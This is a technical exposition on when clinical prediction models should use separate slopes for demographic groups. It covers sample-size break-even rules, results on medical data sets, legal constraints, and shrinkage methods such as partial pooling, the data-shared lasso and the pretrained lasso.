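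$$\text{cost of coupling} = \max_{\text{populations}}\left[\,\text{loss of best shared-weight model} - \text{loss of best separate models}\,\right]$$

The two measures differ in the following example. A clinic has one yes-or-no test and two groups of equal size, and half of each group tests positive. In group A, everyone who tests positive is ill and everyone who tests negative is healthy. In group B, the reverse is true.

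| Model | Errors in A | Errors in B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, same prediction for all | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Intercept-only | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Separate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The benefit-of-splitting is 50 percentage points, because the worst-off group's error falls from 50% to zero. Separate models have an overall error 25 points lower than the intercept-only model. Dwork and colleagues prove that the cost of coupling is at least one quarter for linear classifiers, for linear regression with squared error, and for decision trees with a limited number of leaves. Their proof extends to logistic regression. The cost of coupling is zero for trees of unlimited size, because such a tree can split on group first and then grow a separate subtree for each group.

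The cost of coupling is defined for the worst possible population, so a figure of one quarter shows how badly shared weights can fail but does not predict how they will perform for real patients. Dwork and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on 47 OpenML data sets, again using an ordinary feature as the group. Performance improved on many data sets and fell on far fewer.

### Counting parameters

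Each extra slope takes data to estimate. With 26 features, three age bands and two sexes, as in the sleep apnea data, the models have these numbers of parameters:

| Model | Calculation | Parameters | Apnea cases per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 26 slopes + 1 intercept | 27 | 9.8 |
| One-hot columns | 27 + 1 for sex + 2 for age | 30 | 8.8 |
| Crossed intercepts | 26 slopes + 6 intercepts | 32 | 8.3 |
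| Separate models | 6 × 27 | 162 | 1.6 |

(Suriyakumar and colleagues list age and sex among the 26 features. Leaving these out gives parameter counts of 25, 28, 30 and 150.) Separate intercepts add few parameters, while separate slopes multiply the number of parameters by the number of groups. A third attribute with two values, such as smoking status, would double the groups to 12 and the parameters to 324, and leave an average of 96 patients per group.

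The average also hides the smallest groups, such as the 48 women under 30. Groups this small are common in medicine. *KAISEN* (2026) audits clinical risk models for differences between groups, and its benchmark includes 78 group cells. The median cell has 308 held-out patients, and 54 cells have fewer than 500. The smallest cell, Black patients without insurance, has 30.

*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) explains that too few people per parameter leads to overfitting, and that current rules choose the sample so that expected performance reaches a target, such as an average recalibration slope of 0.9 on new patients. (An average of 0.9 means that a single data set can do worse.) A common approximation for the expected recalibration slope is

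$$1 - \frac{d}{LR}$$

where d is the number of slopes and LR is the likelihood-ratio statistic that compares the model with one that has only an intercept. With 26 slopes, a recalibration slope of 0.9 requires a statistic of 260. If 23% of the 48 young women have apnea, even a model that fits them perfectly reaches only 52. A model with an AUC of 0.75, which is what Suriyakumar and colleagues got on the test data with one-hot columns, would need roughly 1,600 patients in each group.

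### When a group's own slope beats the shared one

A good stand-alone model needs those 1,600 patients. A developer who already has a shared slope should instead ask whether the group's own slope would predict better than the shared one. The shared slope is wrong for the group by a fixed amount, while the group's own slope is right on average but noisy.

Suppose a group has n_g patients, a feature has variance v in that group, and the group's true slope differs from the shared slope by δ. For a patient whose value lies x units from the group's average, the shared slope puts the prediction off by δx. The average of the squared error is vδ². The group's own estimated slope has a sampling variance of σ²/(n_g v), where σ² is the noise variance of the outcome, so its average squared error is v times that, or σ²/n_g. The group's own slope wins when

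$$\delta^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{n_g v}$$

In other words, the squared difference has to exceed the sampling variance of the group's slope. In logistic regression, 1/(p(1−p)) takes the place of σ², as in the power calculations, and the condition becomes

$$n_g > \frac{1}{p(1-p)\,v\,\delta^2}$$

For a feature with a variance of 1, the break-even group sizes are:

| Outcome rate p | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.1 |
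|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 44 | 100 | 400 |
| 20% | 25 | 69 | 156 | 625 |
| 5% | 84 | 234 | 526 | 2,105 |
| 1% | 404 | 1,122 | 2,525 | 10,101 |

At an outcome rate of 20%, a group needs about 70 people to break even if its slope differs by 0.3 and 625 if it differs by 0.1. For rare outcomes, the number of cases matters, and a group needs about 1/(vδ²) to break even, which is 11 for a difference of 0.3 and 100 for a difference of 0.1. The same rule gives the smallest difference worth fitting, which is about 0.34 per standard deviation of the feature for the 48 women under 30 and 0.11 for the 447 men aged 30 to 60.

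#### Break-even and significance

At break-even, the true difference is one standard error of the group's slope, and a test at the 5% level detects it only 17% of the time. Reaching 80% power requires a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which takes about eight times as many patients. A developer who fits group slopes only after a significant test will therefore reject many that would have improved predictions.

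The developer doesn't know δ, and its squared estimate is too large on average because of noise. Even when the true difference is zero, the squared estimate averages one squared standard error. Subtracting that excess raises the threshold for the estimate to about 1.4 standard errors, which corresponds to a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2. This threshold is sensible for one feature chosen in advance but far too lenient for selecting among 130 product terms, because about one in six terms with no true difference would pass by chance.

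The rule leaves out several complications:

- It treats the shared slope as exact. With two groups, the required n_g falls by a factor of 1−π, where π is the group's share of the data, because the shared slope is noisy too. For a 10% minority this hardly matters.
- It assumes that the feature is unrelated to the others in the model. If the other features explain half of its variance, only the remaining half helps to estimate its slope, and the group has to be twice as large.
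- It relies on large-sample theory. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* warns that such approximations work best when there are enough participants and outcome events and not too many predictors, and recommends checking the final choice by simulation.

#### One slope or all of them

With d uncorrelated features, estimating all the group's slopes costs d times as much as estimating one, while only the features whose slopes really differ bring a gain:

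$$n_g > \frac{d}{p(1-p)\,\sum_j v_j\delta_j^2}$$

Suppose the outcome rate is 20% and one of 26 slopes differs by 0.3 between groups, while the rest are equal. Adding a single product term for that feature starts to help when the group has about 70 people, but a separate model needs about 1,800 because it also re-estimates the other 25 slopes. If all 26 slopes differ by 0.3, a separate model starts to help at about 70 people too.

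This explains why advice on separate models varies so much. Smolyak and colleagues consider them appropriate when groups are sufficiently distinct. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) compares individual and pooled slopes in data with repeated observations on many individuals, judging both by their error on a new observation. It warns that pooled slopes can be severely biased unless the individual slopes are very similar. Each view is right for some values of δ and n. Methods that pull a group's slopes toward the average reduce the amount of data needed, because they allow estimates between fully separate and fully pooled slopes.

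#### The precision of one patient's risk

A model can break even on average and still give individual patients very uncertain predictions. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) criticize current sample-size guidance for continuous outcomes because it aims to limit overfitting and does not address the precision of predictions. They argue that wide intervals around predictions can undermine both clinical usefulness and fairness. An earlier paper in the series, by Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), covers yes-or-no outcomes.

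The apnea data show how wide such intervals can be. For a model with 27 parameters, the average variance of a predicted log-odds is about 27/(n p(1−p)). For a patient with a predicted risk of 23% this gives:

| Training data | Patients | 95% interval for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, generic model | 1,152 | 13% to 38% |
| Men 30 to 60, own model | 447 | 9% to 48% |
| Women under 30, own model | 48 | 1% to 91% |

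The last interval is too wide to be useful to a doctor, and the true uncertainty is even greater because the approximation fails for so small a group. With 27 parameters and around 11 cases, a logistic regression may separate the sick from the healthy perfectly, in which case its slopes grow without limit. US heart-risk equations with separate weights by sex and race had a milder form of this overfitting.

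### Separate models on six medical data sets

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained separate logistic regressions for each group in six medical data sets and compared them with the generic model on held-out patients. The AUCs were:

| Data | Patients | One-hot columns | Separate models | Group with the worst change | Group with the best change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 0.870 | 0.817 | −0.190 | +0.039 |
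| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 0.750 | 0.803 | −0.005 | +0.119 |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU | 1,341 | 0.768 | 0.762 | −0.104 | +0.096 |
| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC | 5,289 | 0.854 | 0.870 | +0.006 | +0.053 |
| Intensive care, SAPS II | 7,797 | 0.890 | 0.888 | −0.246 | +0.017 |
| Intensive care, MIMIC | 25,366 | 0.848 | 0.880 | +0.011 | +0.114 |

The last two columns give the change from the generic model to the separate models. (The appendix lists 21,139 patients for the last data set.) Accuracy fell considerably on the heart data, which have 26 features, four groups and 181 patients. Every group gained in both MIMIC data sets, which have thousands of patients. The SAPS II data show that the size of the smallest group matters more than the total number of patients. One of the groups, which are defined by HIV status and age, lost 0.246 of AUC although the data set has 7,797 patients.

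The apnea result is better than expected from the parameter counts. Some slopes in those data may differ between groups by much more than 0.3, which would make separate models worthwhile even for moderately sized groups. Chance could also explain the result, or at least the changes in single groups. With 20% of the patients held out, a group of 48 has about ten test patients, and an AUC computed on ten people can easily be off by 0.1 or more.

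### How loose a general guarantee is

Suriyakumar and colleagues also derive a number of people that guarantees a positive gain in the population, given a positive gain in the training data. Let ε be a group's training gain, α the accepted chance of being wrong, and D the VC dimension of the family of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and for linear classifiers with 26 features and an intercept it is 27. The guarantee holds when

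$$n_g \ge \frac{4D\,\log\!\left(\frac{2n_g}{D}+1\right)+\log\!\left(\frac{8}{\alpha}\right)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The inequality has to be solved by trial and error because n_g appears on both sides. For D = 27, a gain of five points and α = 0.05, the group needs about 452,000 people. The paper's proof has the "+1" outside the logarithm, which raises the number to about 500,000. Even the larger gain of 11.3 points for the women under 30 would require about 73,000 women in that group, and the data contain 48.

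The number is so large because the guarantee has to hold for every population and every pair of models in the family, including pairs chosen because they happened to do well in training. A developer who fixes two models before testing them on new patients needs far less data. If the two models give different predictions for 15% of the group, about 460 held-out people are enough to detect a five-point gain with 80% power, roughly a thousandth of the number the guarantee requires.

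Wang and colleagues' bound for limited data is similarly loose. With 27 parameters and 8,000 people in each group, its allowance for sampling error is 1.09, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. Such bounds correctly imply that separate models are riskier with more parameters and smaller groups, but they are no use for choosing a sample size.

### Sharper results for linear models

Much tighter results exist for linear regression. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study two groups whose true coefficients differ. They focus on a single linear model for both groups, but when one group gets all the weight, the problem reduces to that group's own regression.

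For that case they cite an earlier proof that ordinary least squares has the lowest possible worst-case error, and that knowing how the features are distributed doesn't help. The expected excess error is about σ²d/n for a group of n people and d features. If the features follow a normal distribution, the exact figure is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

With 26 features and 48 people, the approximation gives 0.54σ² and the exact formula 1.24σ². The break-even rule for a full set of slopes therefore underestimates how many people a small group needs, and a developer should add d + 1 to the number it gives. The proof also implies that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this estimation error using only the group's own data. Reducing it requires information from outside the group or assumptions about the group's slopes.

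A shared slope also has estimation error. It depends on how much the feature varies in each group, and a small sample gives only an imprecise estimate of that variance. In the made-up apnea models (slopes of 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men), a sample that overstates the women's variance by 20% moves the shared slope from 1.0 to 1.05, even if the developer knows both groups' slopes exactly. If the slopes were equal, the mistake would have no effect. Fallah and colleagues show that this extra error grows with the squared distance between the groups' weights, and that it disappears if the developer knows the variances and correlations of the features, for example from a large set of records without outcomes.

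Sampling noise can also shift error from one group to the other. If it moves the shared slope from 1.0 to 1.1, the squared error in the women's slope falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and in the men's slope it rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The total hardly changes, from 0.50 to 0.52. In large samples, each group has about an even chance of doing better than the developer intended, at the other's expense.

For a model that must use the same slopes for every group, these results suggest two ways to collect data, depending on how much the groups' weights differ. If the weights are similar, it is better to collect data from more people in the group that counts more in the objective, has noisier outcomes or has more variable features. If the weights differ a lot, roughly equal numbers are better, even when the objective favors one group.

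### Costs other than data

#### Asking for the attribute

A model with group slopes needs the group attribute for every prediction. Age and sex are usually on file, but some attributes are sensitive, such as HIV status, and others take a medical test to establish. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a model should require such information only if doing so improves predictions for the group that discloses it, since a leak could harm its members.

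When people report their own attributes, telling the truth gives everyone the best expected accuracy if each group's own predictions are more accurate for it than the generic model's or any other group's. Otherwise, some people do better by withholding the attribute or giving a false answer. In a model of deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that test error for men recorded as "other" race would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race.

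Recording a person's group incorrectly also causes larger errors in a group-slope model. In the made-up apnea models, recording a woman as a man changes her log-odds by 0.6 in the intercept-only model, whatever her weight. In the group-slope model, the same mistake at a body mass index of 45 lowers her estimated risk from 96% to 67%. Dwork and colleagues add that group boundaries can be ambiguous and that the method doesn't specify how finely a developer should divide people.

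A clinic may still need to record an attribute that its model doesn't use, because without it nobody can measure the model's errors in each group. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend telling patients whether the information is used for prediction or for measuring errors.

#### Different scores for the same features

Any personalized model can give different scores to two people who differ only in their group. With group intercepts, the gap is a fixed number of points, which a doctor can explain. With group slopes, the gap depends on the other features and can change sign, as it does in the made-up apnea models. In those models, with a referral threshold of 50%, a woman with a body mass index of 35 gets a sleep study and a man with the same index does not.

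That difference is justified if the slopes are right. If they come from noise or biased labels, the man loses a test for no good reason, and he can't easily spot the mistake because it affects only some combinations of features. Dwork and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately use separate classifiers to discriminate, by choosing an objective that favors one group.

#### Legal limits

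Of the three main areas, US law is strictest on employment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Slopes that differ by one of these attributes would almost certainly violate that ban. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Fallah and colleagues write that automated hiring systems typically apply a single model to all applicants for legal reasons. Dwork and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions merely using different weights for different groups is illegal in hiring.

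The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from basing decisions on race or sex. According to Fallah and colleagues, people commonly interpret it as also ruling out different predictive models for different groups. Age is a partial exception. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, describes lenders that use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else, which amounts to slopes that differ by age. A lender that uses a separate scorecard for older applicants must make sure that the system does not count age against people aged 62 or over.

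Where the law requires shared slopes, a developer can still add curved terms and products of ordinary features, as in the interval example. This helps most when those features differ between the groups, but a feature that mainly identifies the group can also cause legal problems.

Health care has no comparable general ban, and models with slopes that differ by sex or age are lawful in principle. A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires federally funded providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Successive administrations have rewritten the rules under this section, so a hospital needs to check the current text. Race gets the closest scrutiny. Suriyakumar and colleagues advise including it in a clinical model only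 when there is evidence of a gain, because it may stand in for social conditions that a hospital or a government could change.

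## Fitting group slopes when some groups are small

Small groups don't have enough data for separate models, but several methods lie between separate models and a single shared set of slopes. The simplest method estimates two numbers per group and shares the rest of the model. The most flexible method fits a separate model for a group only if the group does better with it.

### Recalibrating the score

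The recalibration regression from the slope tests, $\text{log-odds} = \alpha_g + \beta_g z$, can also serve as the final model. The groups share the relative weights of the features, but each has its own α and β. Each patient's score z should come from a model trained without that patient, because otherwise β comes out too high. The developer can get these scores by cross-validation, splitting the data into, say, five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four.

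By the break-even rule, fitting a new slope β for a group of 48 patients with a 23% risk helps if the true β differs from 1 by more than about 0.34, assuming the score has a standard deviation of 1. Fitting a new intercept helps if the shared model predicts an average risk of 23% but the group's true average risk is below about 18% or above about 30%.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, used a fixed classifier to compare how often news and party manifestos in nine languages appeal to values such as security. Corrections fitted to each language's own annotated documents recovered 86% of the significant differences between languages, while simple counts recovered 49%. About 20 annotated documents per language were enough to do better than simple counts on the clearest differences. Documents averaged 28 sentences, so that is about 560 labeled cases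 per group, and the study estimated shares, which is easier than predicting individual cases.

Recalibration suits very small groups and models that the developer cannot retrain. It can't correct the weights of individual features, and it leaves the ranking within the group unchanged as long as β is positive.

### Adding a few interactions

To change individual weights, the developer adds product terms for a short list S of features:

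$$\text{log-odds} = a_g + \sum_j b_j x_j + \sum_{j \in S} d_{gj}\,x_j$$

Here b is the shared slope of feature j and d is group g's difference from it, which is zero in one reference group. Groups share every slope outside S. This approach is the best choice when the developer knows in advance which feature behaves differently, as Zink and colleagues did with family history. It fails when S omits a feature whose slope differs between groups, because that feature keeps its shared slope.

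If nobody knows which features belong on the list, a penalty can select them. The lasso is a regression that adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The developer applies the penalty to the departures only:

$$\text{minimize}\quad -\ell + \lambda \sum_g \sum_j |d_{gj}|$$

With uncorrelated features, the penalty shrinks every departure toward zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.3, a departure of 0.9 becomes 0.6 and a departure of 0.2 becomes 0. The amount depends on λ, which is chosen by cross-validation.

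The shared slopes b, or main effects, have to stay outside the penalty because otherwise the result can depend on how the developer codes the groups. If g is 1 for women and the lasso drops b while keeping d, the men's slope is zero. If g were 1 for men, the same procedure could give women a slope of zero instead. Reluctant interaction modeling, which Craig, Pilanci and colleagues (2024) describe in *Pretraining and the Lasso*, protects main effects in another way. It fits the main effects alone, looks for products that correlate with what this model leaves unexplained, and then fits the unexplained part with the main effects and the selected products. This also avoids computing with all the products at once when there are thousands of features.

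A group attribute with many categories, such as the hospital, produces too many interaction terms even with a short list of features. Carrizosa, Restrepo and Romero Morales (2024), in *A Binarization Approach to Model Interactions Between Categorical Predictors*, merge the categories of each attribute into two sets. On 967 German credit records with 13 categorical features, this cut the number of coefficients for all pairwise interactions from 379 to 34, with accuracy comparable to the lasso's. Logistic regression with all the interactions predicted poorly. Their method can compare categories by their main effects, their interactions or a mixture of both, but the experiments gave the interactions no direct weight. A developer interested in slopes should give them some weight, because otherwise two hospitals with similar intercepts and opposite slopes may end up in the same set.

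A single λ is harder on small groups. When software rescales every column to the same spread, as lasso programs usually do, a departure survives roughly if

$$|\delta|\,\sqrt{v\,n_g/n} > \lambda$$

where δ is the true departure and v the feature's variance in the group. The 48 women under 30 therefore need a departure three times as large as the 447 men aged 30 to 60 before their product term enters the model. Without the rescaling, it would have to be nine times as large.

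### Partial pooling

A lasso departure is either in the model or out of it. Partial pooling keeps all of them and shrinks each according to how well the data determine it. The model treats the groups' slopes as draws from a common distribution:

$$b_g \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

Here μ is the average slope and τ is the between-group spread, the typical distance of a group's slope from the average. If a group's own data give a slope with standard error s, the partially pooled estimate is

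$$\tilde b_g = w_g\,\hat b_g + (1-w_g)\,\mu, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2}$$

Suppose a group's own slope is 1.4, the average is 0.8, the spread is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.6. The weight is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92. With more patients and the same observed slope, the estimate moves toward the group's own data:

| Patients in the group | Standard error | Weight on own slope | Estimate |
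|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 63 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 251 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.28 |

The patient numbers assume a 23% risk and a feature with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to the other features. In the second row, the spread equals the standard error, so a shared slope and a separate slope are equally accurate. Partial pooling removes the need to choose between them. In the first row, the average squared error of the slope is 0.36 with the group's own estimate, 0.09 with the average slope and 0.072 with partial pooling. Partial pooling has a lower error than either alternative at any group size.

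That result assumes that μ and τ are known. Software for mixed-effects models estimates them together with the slopes, and it needs many groups to estimate τ well. Even if the six groups' slopes in the apnea data were known exactly and had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.19 to 0.74, and the weight in the example could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.60. With two groups, the estimate of τ is often zero. The software then gives both groups the shared slope, and the developer may not notice. A developer with few groups should set τ from earlier studies or choose it by cross-validation.

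Partial pooling is a good default for ten or more groups of uneven size, such as hospitals or ethnic groups. For ordered groups such as age bands, a related method, the Laplacian regularized stratified model, pulls each group's slopes toward those of groups that the developer has marked as similar. The slopes for patients over 60 then depend more on data from patients aged 30 to 60 than on data from those under 30.

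### The data-shared lasso

With hundreds of features, most departures are probably zero and many features don't matter in any group. The data-shared lasso, which Gross and Tibshirani introduced in 2016, handles both at once by splitting each group's weights into a common vector β and a departure Δ:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \text{training error} + \lambda\left(\|\beta\|_1 + \sum_g r_g\,\|\Delta_g\|_1\right)$$

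The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values, and group g's weights are β + Δ_g. A large r penalizes departures from β heavily and moves the model toward a single shared set of weights, while a small r allows nearly separate models. Ordinary lasso software can fit this model if the developer adds a copy of all the features for each group, with zeros for everyone outside the group, and multiplies the penalty on each copy by r.

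The penalty also determines what the common slope β represents. When the data determine each group's slope precisely and r is 1, the penalty is smallest if β is the median of a set containing the groups' slopes and zero. In the made-up apnea models, the slopes are 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men, so β is 0.5, and the departures from it are 1.0 for women and zero for men. If r is below one half, β falls to zero and the result is two separate lassos. With several groups, the common slope is less sensitive to outliers than the average in partial pooling, because one unusual group hardly moves a median.

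This method is useful when the developer wants one fit and a short list of where groups differ. Like the lasso on product terms, it tends to drop small groups' departures unless the developer gives those groups a smaller r.

### The pretrained lasso

The data-shared lasso puts no link between the features that matter overall and those that matter in one group. Craig and colleagues add such a link by fitting the model in two stages, in the way that engineers pretrain a neural network on a large collection of images before tuning it on a small one:

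1. Fit one lasso to all patients. Keep its prediction and the set S of features to which it gives a nonzero weight.
2. Choose a number α between 0 and 1. For each group, multiply the overall prediction by 1−α and use the result as an offset, a term that enters the group's model with a fixed weight of 1.
3. Give each feature in S a penalty factor of 1 and every other feature a factor of 1/α. The lasso multiplies its penalty on a feature by this factor.
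4. Fit a lasso with this offset and these factors to the group's patients alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several values of α and keep the one with the lowest cross-validated error, separately for each group.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the final model for group g is

$$\text{log-odds} = (1-\alpha)(a_0 + x\cdot\beta_0) + a_g + x\cdot\beta_g$$

where a₀ and β₀ come from the first stage and a_g and β_g from the second. The second stage only has to explain what the offset leaves over.

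| α | Share of the overall prediction in the offset | Penalty on features outside S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | infinite, so they stay out | overall model, with small adjustments |
| 0.5 | half | doubled | in between |
| 1 | none | same as for S | separate lasso for each group |

Craig and colleagues tested the method on 714 patients with one of three cancers, of whom 160 relapsed. The features were the activity levels of 2,000 genes. They measured accuracy by the C-index, which extends the AUC to outcomes that happen over time: it is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk relapses first. On the 20% of patients they kept for testing, the results were:

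| | Pancreatic | Prostate | Stomach | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 72 | 384 | 258 | 714 |
| Overall model | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Separate lassos | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Pretrained lasso | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Genes used, separate | 1 | 11 | 40 | 52 |
| Genes used, pretrained | 22 | 27 | 16 | 33 |

The overall model ranks patients with the same cancer no better than chance, so its 0.62 must come from telling the three cancers apart. The pretrained lasso has the highest total. It gains most on the smallest group, where the separate lasso selected only one gene, and gains nothing on prostate cancer, where 384 patients were enough to fit a separate model. None of the models is useful for stomach cancer.

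The 0.76 for pancreatic cancer could easily be off by 0.1 or more, because the test set is a fifth of 72 patients, or about 14. Craig and colleagues also describe choosing the 2,000 genes by their relation to relapse before they describe splitting off the test patients. If they included the test patients when choosing the genes, all the scores are somewhat too high.

Their simulations, with ten groups of 100 cases and 500 features, support the method. Pretraining did about as well as having the other groups' data when the groups shared their important features, and it did not hurt performance when they shared none.

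The pretrained lasso is the method to try when there are far more features than patients and the same features probably matter in most groups, though with different weights. It works poorly for a feature whose slopes have opposite signs in different groups, because the slopes cancel in the overall fit, the feature is left out of S, and its coefficient is then penalized more heavily in every group's fit. If a group has too few patients for the second stage to detect any differences, its slopes are 1−α times the overall ones, which may be too small for any group.

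### Borrowing down-weighted data from other groups

All of the penalties above work on coefficients. Dwork and colleagues work on the data: they train a separate model for each group, but let it use everybody's records and count each outsider as a fraction θ of a person:

$$\text{minimize}\quad n_g\,\text{error}_g + \theta\,n_{-g}\,\text{error}_{-g}$$

Here −g means everyone outside the group. Setting θ = 0 gives separate models, and setting θ = 1 gives the generic model. Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can use this method, including boosted trees. It is sensible to include a column for the group, so that the borrowed records influence the slopes while the group's own data determine its intercept.

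The best θ balances noise against bias. With one feature, the group's slope becomes a weighted average of its own slope and that of the others, and minimizing the expected squared error gives

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1 + n_{-g}\,v\,\delta^2\,p(1-p)}$$

where δ is the difference between the two slopes, v is the feature's variance and p the outcome rate. For the 48 women under 30 and the 1,104 other patients in the apnea data, with v = 1 and p = 23%:

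| Difference in slopes δ | θ | Borrowed patients, in effect | Others' share of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,104 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 374 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 59 | 55% |
| 1.0 | 0.005 | 6 | 10% |

θ does not depend on the group's own size. With more women under 30 in the data, patients from other groups would have a smaller share in determining the slope, but each of them would keep the same weight.

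Nobody knows δ in practice. Dwork and colleagues derive an error bound with one term for sampling noise and another for bias from borrowed data, which grows with the other groups' share of the total weight. The θ that minimizes this bound is exactly zero once the group is large enough. In their OpenML experiments, however, they chose θ separately for each group by cross-validation. The models were linear regressions with at most 20 features, and each group had at least 100 people. The published version, *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (2018), reports that on a number of data sets, the model with shared weights clearly beat separate models that borrowed nothing. It also reports that borrowing significantly improved the separate models on a number of data sets.

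The method still depends on choosing θ well from a small sample. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) point out in *Fairness without Harm* that some groups in these experiments did worse even with borrowed data.

### Splitting only where every group prefers its own model

Ustun, Liu and Parkes start from two conditions that separate models should meet on new patients. Rationality means that no group has a higher error with its assigned model than with the generic model. Envy-freeness means that no group would have a lower error with another group's model. Both conditions apply to the smallest groups that the attributes define, such as women over 60, even when several of these groups share a model.

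To find models that meet them, they build a tree:

1. Start with the generic model for everyone.
2. List the possible splits, such as dividing everyone by sex or only the women by age. A split qualifies if every new group has at least one case of each label and at least as many people as there are features.
3. For each qualifying split, train a linear classifier on each new group's data alone. They count errors directly, because minimizing a stand-in such as the log loss can leave a group worse off even on the training data.
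4. Keep the split with the lowest violation score, which is an upper bound on the probability that some group would be better off with a different model. Record the tree and go back to step 2 until no split qualifies.
5. Test every recorded tree on held-out patients and discard those in which a group does worse than it would with the generic model or another group's model. Of the rest, choose the one with the lowest error, either overall or in the worst-off group.

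Step 5 uses McNemar's test, which compares how often each of two classifiers is right, using only the patients on whom they disagree. The final tree may split women by age and keep the men in one group, or it may not split at all.

In the violation score, a group of n people whose own model beats an alternative by ε contributes

$$4\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For the 48 women under 30, whose training gain was 11.3 points, the score is 2.9, which is useless as a bound on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. With a gain of five points, the group would need about 3,500 people to bring the score below 0.05. In data of ordinary size, the score therefore only serves to rank the candidate splits. The minimum-size rule is also lenient, since a group of 48 patients with 26 features satisfies it. Almost all the protection comes from the held-out test, which has little power in small groups.

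The procedure suits a developer who has several group attributes available, doesn't know which to use, and may have to justify asking for them. Its weakness is that, after a split, each group's model is still trained only on that group's data, so a small group must either stay in a larger one or lose all the information in the other groups' data. A developer could use down-weighted records or partial pooling inside each branch.

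### Shrinkage can bring the harm back

Methods that let small groups borrow strength pull their slopes toward those of other groups, and in most of these methods the largest groups have the most influence. The only exception is choosing a short list of interactions in advance. When a small group's true slopes differ from the others, this shrinkage brings back some of the error that group slopes were meant to remove.

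In the partial pooling example, the average slope was 0.8, the spread was 0.3 and the standard error was 0.6. If the group's true slope is −1.0, the expected estimate is 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.44, which has the wrong sign. The group would need about three times as many patients before the expected estimate became negative. Until then, the model treats the group much as the intercept-only model treated group B among the 56 people.

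Partial pooling has the lowest average error across groups, but for a few atypical groups it does worse than using the group's own estimate. In the example, a group's own noisy slope estimate is better if its true slope is more than about 0.73 from the average. If the slopes follow the assumed distribution, only about one group in 70 is that far from the average. If they don't, for example because one group's data come from a different instrument, the method can't separate a real outlier from a noisy estimate until more data arrive.

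Developers can limit the damage by leaving a product term unpenalized where there is outside evidence that a slope differs, or by pulling a group toward similar groups instead of toward the overall average. Above all, they should choose the amount of shrinkage by the error in each group, as Craig and colleagues do with α and Dwork and colleagues do with θ. If they choose a single λ by total error, the majority's data will mostly determine it. The smallest groups will still have few patients for making that choice, so the generic model should remain an option for them.

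### Whether flexible models settle the matter

Boosted trees and neural networks can learn interactions that nobody specified, so adding the group column is often enough to capture group-specific slopes when every group has thousands of people. In small groups, these models face the same shortage of data, and nothing in their training specifically favors fitting those groups well.

Tree methods usually add one split at a time, choosing the split that reduces the total error most. In the earlier example of a clinic with one yes-or-no test and two groups of equal size, a positive test means illness in group A and health in group B. Splitting on the group leaves half the patients ill on each side, and so does splitting on the test. Neither split reduces the error, so a program that requires some improvement at every split never finds the interaction, although two levels of splits would remove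 all errors. Real data are rarely so symmetrical, but fitting a pattern confined to 4% of the patients still reduces the total error very little. Such splits come late, and developers often stop training when the total error on held-out patients stops falling, which may be before the program reaches them.

Neural networks can share slopes in their final layer, where the prediction is a weighted sum of features computed by the network. Dwork and colleagues trained linear classifiers on such features to find pictures of suits. Only 44 of the 506 suit pictures showed women. The common classifier's highest-ranked pictures of women included one of a woman in a tuxedo, which is more typical of men, while separate classifiers ranked other pictures higher. Adding a column for gender did not change the common classifier's top ten for women, as one would expect from a new intercept. The example is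 based on four pictures, and both approaches were 94.5% accurate overall.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, tested separate final layers on medical images. The separate classifiers used the features of the generic network, so only the last layer differed between groups. The AUCs, averaged over three runs, were:

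| Images | Groups | Generic | Separate final layers | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | sex | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.848 |
| Skin lesions | age | 0.841 | 0.839 | 0.846 |
| Chest X-rays | sex | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| Chest X-rays | race | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| Glaucoma scans | sex | 0.816 | 0.844 | 0.823 |
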